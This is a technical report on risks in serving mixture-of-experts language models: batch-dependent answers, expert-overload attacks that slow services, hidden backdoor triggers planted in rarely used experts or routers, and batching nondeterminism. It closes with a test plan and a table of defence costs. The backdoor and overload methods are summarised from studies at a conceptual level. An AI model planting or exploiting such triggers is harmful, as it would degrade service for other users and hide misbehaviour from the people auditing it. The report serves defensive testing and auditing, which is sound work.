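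Large servers now seem mostly to avoid dropping tokens. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes a serving program in which the other GPUs wait for the busiest ones. The program shortens the wait by choosing between copies of an expert. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 spreads 256 experts over 320 GPUs when generating text, uses the spare GPUs for copies of the busiest experts, and recomputes the arrangement about every ten minutes. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) takes serving without a cap on tokens per expert as its baseline and proposes adding one for speed.

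There are exceptions. The system in *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) drops 10–20% of tokens and loses about 1% in accuracy, but a personal device usually has no second user to affect. In *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), 20–32% of tokens get no routed expert in the first MoE layer, but a shared expert still processes them.

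Some newer ways of saving time make answers depend on the batch again. When a server generates text, it has to load every expert that any request in the batch needs. If each of 16 requests picks 8 of 128 experts at random, the expected number is

128 × (1 − (1 − 8/128)¹⁶) ≈ 82.

*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to load fewer experts. Each token is still routed to its top few experts, but its remaining places are filled with experts already loaded for other requests. With 16 requests per batch, this cut the time Qwen3-30B-A3B spent in its MoE layers by 39%, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

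However, the quality of a response may then depend on the other requests processed alongside it. With three guaranteed experts per token, the model solved 80.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it could borrow experts, but only 51.2% when it couldn't. Accuracy could be closer to the lower figure for a request that runs alone or alongside requests that all use the same few experts. With five guaranteed experts, the model scored 80.6% without borrowing, about the same as the unmodified model, but it still scored four points lower than the unmodified model on a set of difficult science questions.

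*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) instead sets a fixed number of experts for the whole batch and keeps those whose removal would change the batch's combined output most. With a generous limit, Qwen3-30B-A3B ran 60% faster and stayed within 0.4 points of its normal accuracy. But the method doesn't guarantee any expert to a particular request, so a request that needs unusual experts may lose them, and average benchmark scores would hardly show this.

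### Overloading a few experts

An MoE layer spread over several GPUs finishes only when the busiest GPU does. Suppose the router sends every token to the same k experts. If one of M GPUs holds all k, it does M times the average load. If each GPU holds only e experts, and e is less than k, the maximum is Me/k times the average. For Mixtral (k = 2) on eight GPUs with one expert each, that is 8 × 1/2 = 4 times the average. A dense model does the same feed-forward computation for every token, so an attacker can't unbalance it this way.

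In *RepetitionCurse*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) overloaded experts with highly repetitive prompts, without access to the weights. The table shows how much longer users waited for the first token of an answer when attack prompts made up half or all of a batch.

| Model | 8 GPUs, half | 8 GPUs, all | 32 GPUs, half | 32 GPUs, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61% | 148% | | |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 22% | 53% | 115% |
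| Kimi-Linear-Instruct | 10% | 28% | 32% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 22% | | |

On eight GPUs, the attack raised the share of requests that missed a response-time target from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%. The delays grow as the experts are spread over more GPUs. This is a problem for large services, since LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026) says that serving very large MoE models efficiently often takes 32 GPUs or more.

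Huang and colleagues also tested commercial services, where the attack prompts took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long as normal ones, depending on the model. We can't be sure that routing caused all of the slowdown, because the researchers couldn't see how the services ran the models and didn't time a dense model for comparison.

Rearranging the experts helps only sometimes. Placing the experts that repetitive prompts activate on different GPUs reduced the imbalance for models with 64 to 128 experts, but it didn't help Llama 4 Scout, which runs one expert per token. Choosing between copies of an expert for each batch reacts faster than a ten-minute rearrangement, but it helps only if the overloaded expert has a copy.

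A malicious publisher can also build an overload trigger into the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger the Straggler*, changed only the routers of three models so that a secret phrase sent 92–96% of expert assignments to a few chosen experts. For Mixtral on four GPUs, the phrase made the slowest first-token times 43% longer and cut throughput by 14%. The attack assumes that the publisher knows which GPU will hold which expert, so moving the experts to different GPUs should weaken it.

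### Hidden triggers in rarely used experts

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Wang, Pang and colleagues (*BadMoE*, 2025) put backdoors into two experts that the target task rarely uses, and chose triggers that activate them. Only 1% of the training examples contained the trigger. The backdoor worked more than 98% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of model and task, while performance on ordinary inputs stayed about the same.

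On the same models, conventional backdoors often had nearly as high a success rate as those using rare experts. The comparison also covers only MoE models, so it doesn't show whether dense ones are harder to backdoor.

Seven general defences left the backdoor's success rate above 80%. Deleting the rarely used experts disabled it but substantially harmed performance on unrelated tasks, because an expert that one task rarely uses may be important for another.

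Some attacks also need control of the serving software. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 100% for a backdoor that restricts the router to certain experts when the trigger is present. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version with ordinary routing, it succeeded at most 16% of the time.

*Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor for image models that depends on batch size. A later MoE layer suppresses the backdoor until a large batch exceeds its experts' capacity. The trigger worked less than 9% of the time in batches of up to 32 images, but 76–87% of the time in batches of 128. Four standard detection methods, all run on small batches, missed it.

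This attack requires the victim to use the publisher's settings, which lower the capacity for large batches and drop the most important tokens first. With normal capacity and the standard drop order, the trigger worked less than 3% of the time on ImageNet-100. A team can therefore protect itself from this attack fairly easily by choosing its own serving settings.

### Routing changes without an attacker

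Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two 0.004s together first gives 1.01. Ma and colleagues explain that changing the batch size can make the software select a different low-level routine, which may add numbers in a different order. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) traces how the order in which a program adds the experts' outputs affects later routing and the generated text.

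Batching also affects dense models. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a dense model with 0.5 billion parameters on the same text, first alone and then in batches of 32. The most likely next token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19%), always where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing.

Nobody seems to have measured as carefully how often batch size alone changes which experts are used. Ma and colleagues found that 10% of routing decisions differed, but those differences came from running two different programs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the top expert changed for about 10% of tokens in a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, but the model's weights had also changed slightly between measurements.

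*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) counted how many different answers a model gave to the same prompt in different batches. One dense Qwen3 model gave one answer and another gave two. An MoE model from the same family gave two, and the MoE model gpt-oss-20b gave 3.8 on average. This is only weak evidence that MoE models vary more, because the prompts and software differed between models and nobody recorded which experts the models used.

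Even a small rate of token changes makes failures hard to reproduce. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, 85% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change, and every later token could then differ. A team that sees a harmful answer once may get a harmless one when it repeats the prompt.

To investigate such a failure, the team needs a record of the random seed, the software version, the other requests in the batch and the experts chosen for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 expert choices per token, which take up about 384 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer at one byte each. The team may find it practical to record these choices only during tests and for a sample of live requests.

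### A test plan

1. Choose a dense baseline that costs as much to run. Equal arithmetic per token doesn't guarantee equal cost, because a batch of 16 may load ten times as many experts as a single request. The team should measure the cost per request at its expected batch size and response time, and find a dense model that matches it, or match total parameters if memory is the main constraint.

2. Attack both models with the same budget. For the MoE model, include attacks aimed at the router, and repeat them with the clean input's experts frozen.

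3. Vary the batch. Run each test prompt alone twice to measure ordinary variation, then in full batches with varied neighbours, with similar ones and with highly repetitive ones, and in different positions. Compare accuracy and refusals as well as exact wording. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.1%.

4. Test the load on the planned number of GPUs. Increase the share of repetitive requests and measure how long other users wait.

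5. Audit the experts after every fine-tuning. Compare how often each one runs, and how much its weights have changed, with a trusted earlier version. A large change confined to a few rarely used experts deserves investigation, although an attacker could hide it by changing others too. Check also whether refusals depend on a few experts. The results may not carry over to a retrained model, because retraining can change almost every expert assignment, as Xin found.

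6. Repeat the tests after changing the serving software, the batch settings or the precision of the weights.

The team can measure routing changes in the audit and the batch tests with the overlap ratio that Puigcerver and colleagues used for V-MoE. *What Broke & Why* recommends this ratio over comparing only the top expert, which misses changes among the other experts.

### What the defences cost

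| Defence | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the capacity limit | Slower serving when experts are unevenly busy | Stopped the attack on Mixtral's answer, but leaves the server open to overload |
| Random batch order | Little extra computation | Stopped the same attack in one small test, without a guarantee |
| Copies of busy experts | More GPU memory | In use on large servers, with little evidence against deliberate overload |
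| Smoother routing | Extra training and about half an extra expert per token | No clear gain against a weak text attack |
| Router hardening | Additional adversarial training | Raised a video model's accuracy under the strongest attack from 5% to 34% |
| External filters | Extra computation and some wrongly blocked requests | Can miss fluent triggers |

Choosing a capacity limit means balancing reliable answers against speed. *Capacity-Aware Inference* reports that its limits, which let overflow tokens use other experts, made Mixtral up to 1.85 times as fast without lowering its average score. A service that handles sensitive requests could give up that speed, or batch only requests from the same customer. Batching by customer would keep other customers' text from affecting the answer, but the smaller batches would use the hardware less efficiently.

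Repairing a router after tampering also takes time and may not fully restore the model. Zhang and colleagues retrained Mixtral's poisoned routers for 2.8 hours, after which the trigger no longer overloaded the chosen experts, but the model's perplexity was still 11.15, compared with 9.10 before the tampering. A simple load monitor raised an alarm when 20% of requests contained the trigger, but not when 10% did.

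Filters work better against some attacks than others. A rule against very repetitive prompts might stop the simplest overload attack, but it would also block some legitimate data. A filter for unnatural text would probably miss BadMoE's triggers on short film reviews. For Mixtral, the reviews had an average perplexity of 735 with the trigger and 847 without it, so the trigger made them look slightly more natural.

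### Closed services and released weights

The operator of a closed service controls the batches, the capacity settings and the filters, and can change them after an attack. Attackers can't easily compute the router's gradients or disable experts, but they need only ordinary access to mount an overload attack. The operator should therefore prioritize batch and load tests, and limit how much of a batch one customer can fill.

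A developer that releases weights loses these controls. Anyone can study the router, remove experts or retrain the model, and other operators will choose their own serving settings. Defences trained into the weights are released with the model, but users can remove them. The developer should therefore test the model with experts disabled and after further fine-tuning, and publish the settings under which it measured robustness.

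A team that downloads weights also has to consider tampering. It should get the weights from the original developer where possible, use its own serving code, and run backdoor tests at the batch sizes it will use.
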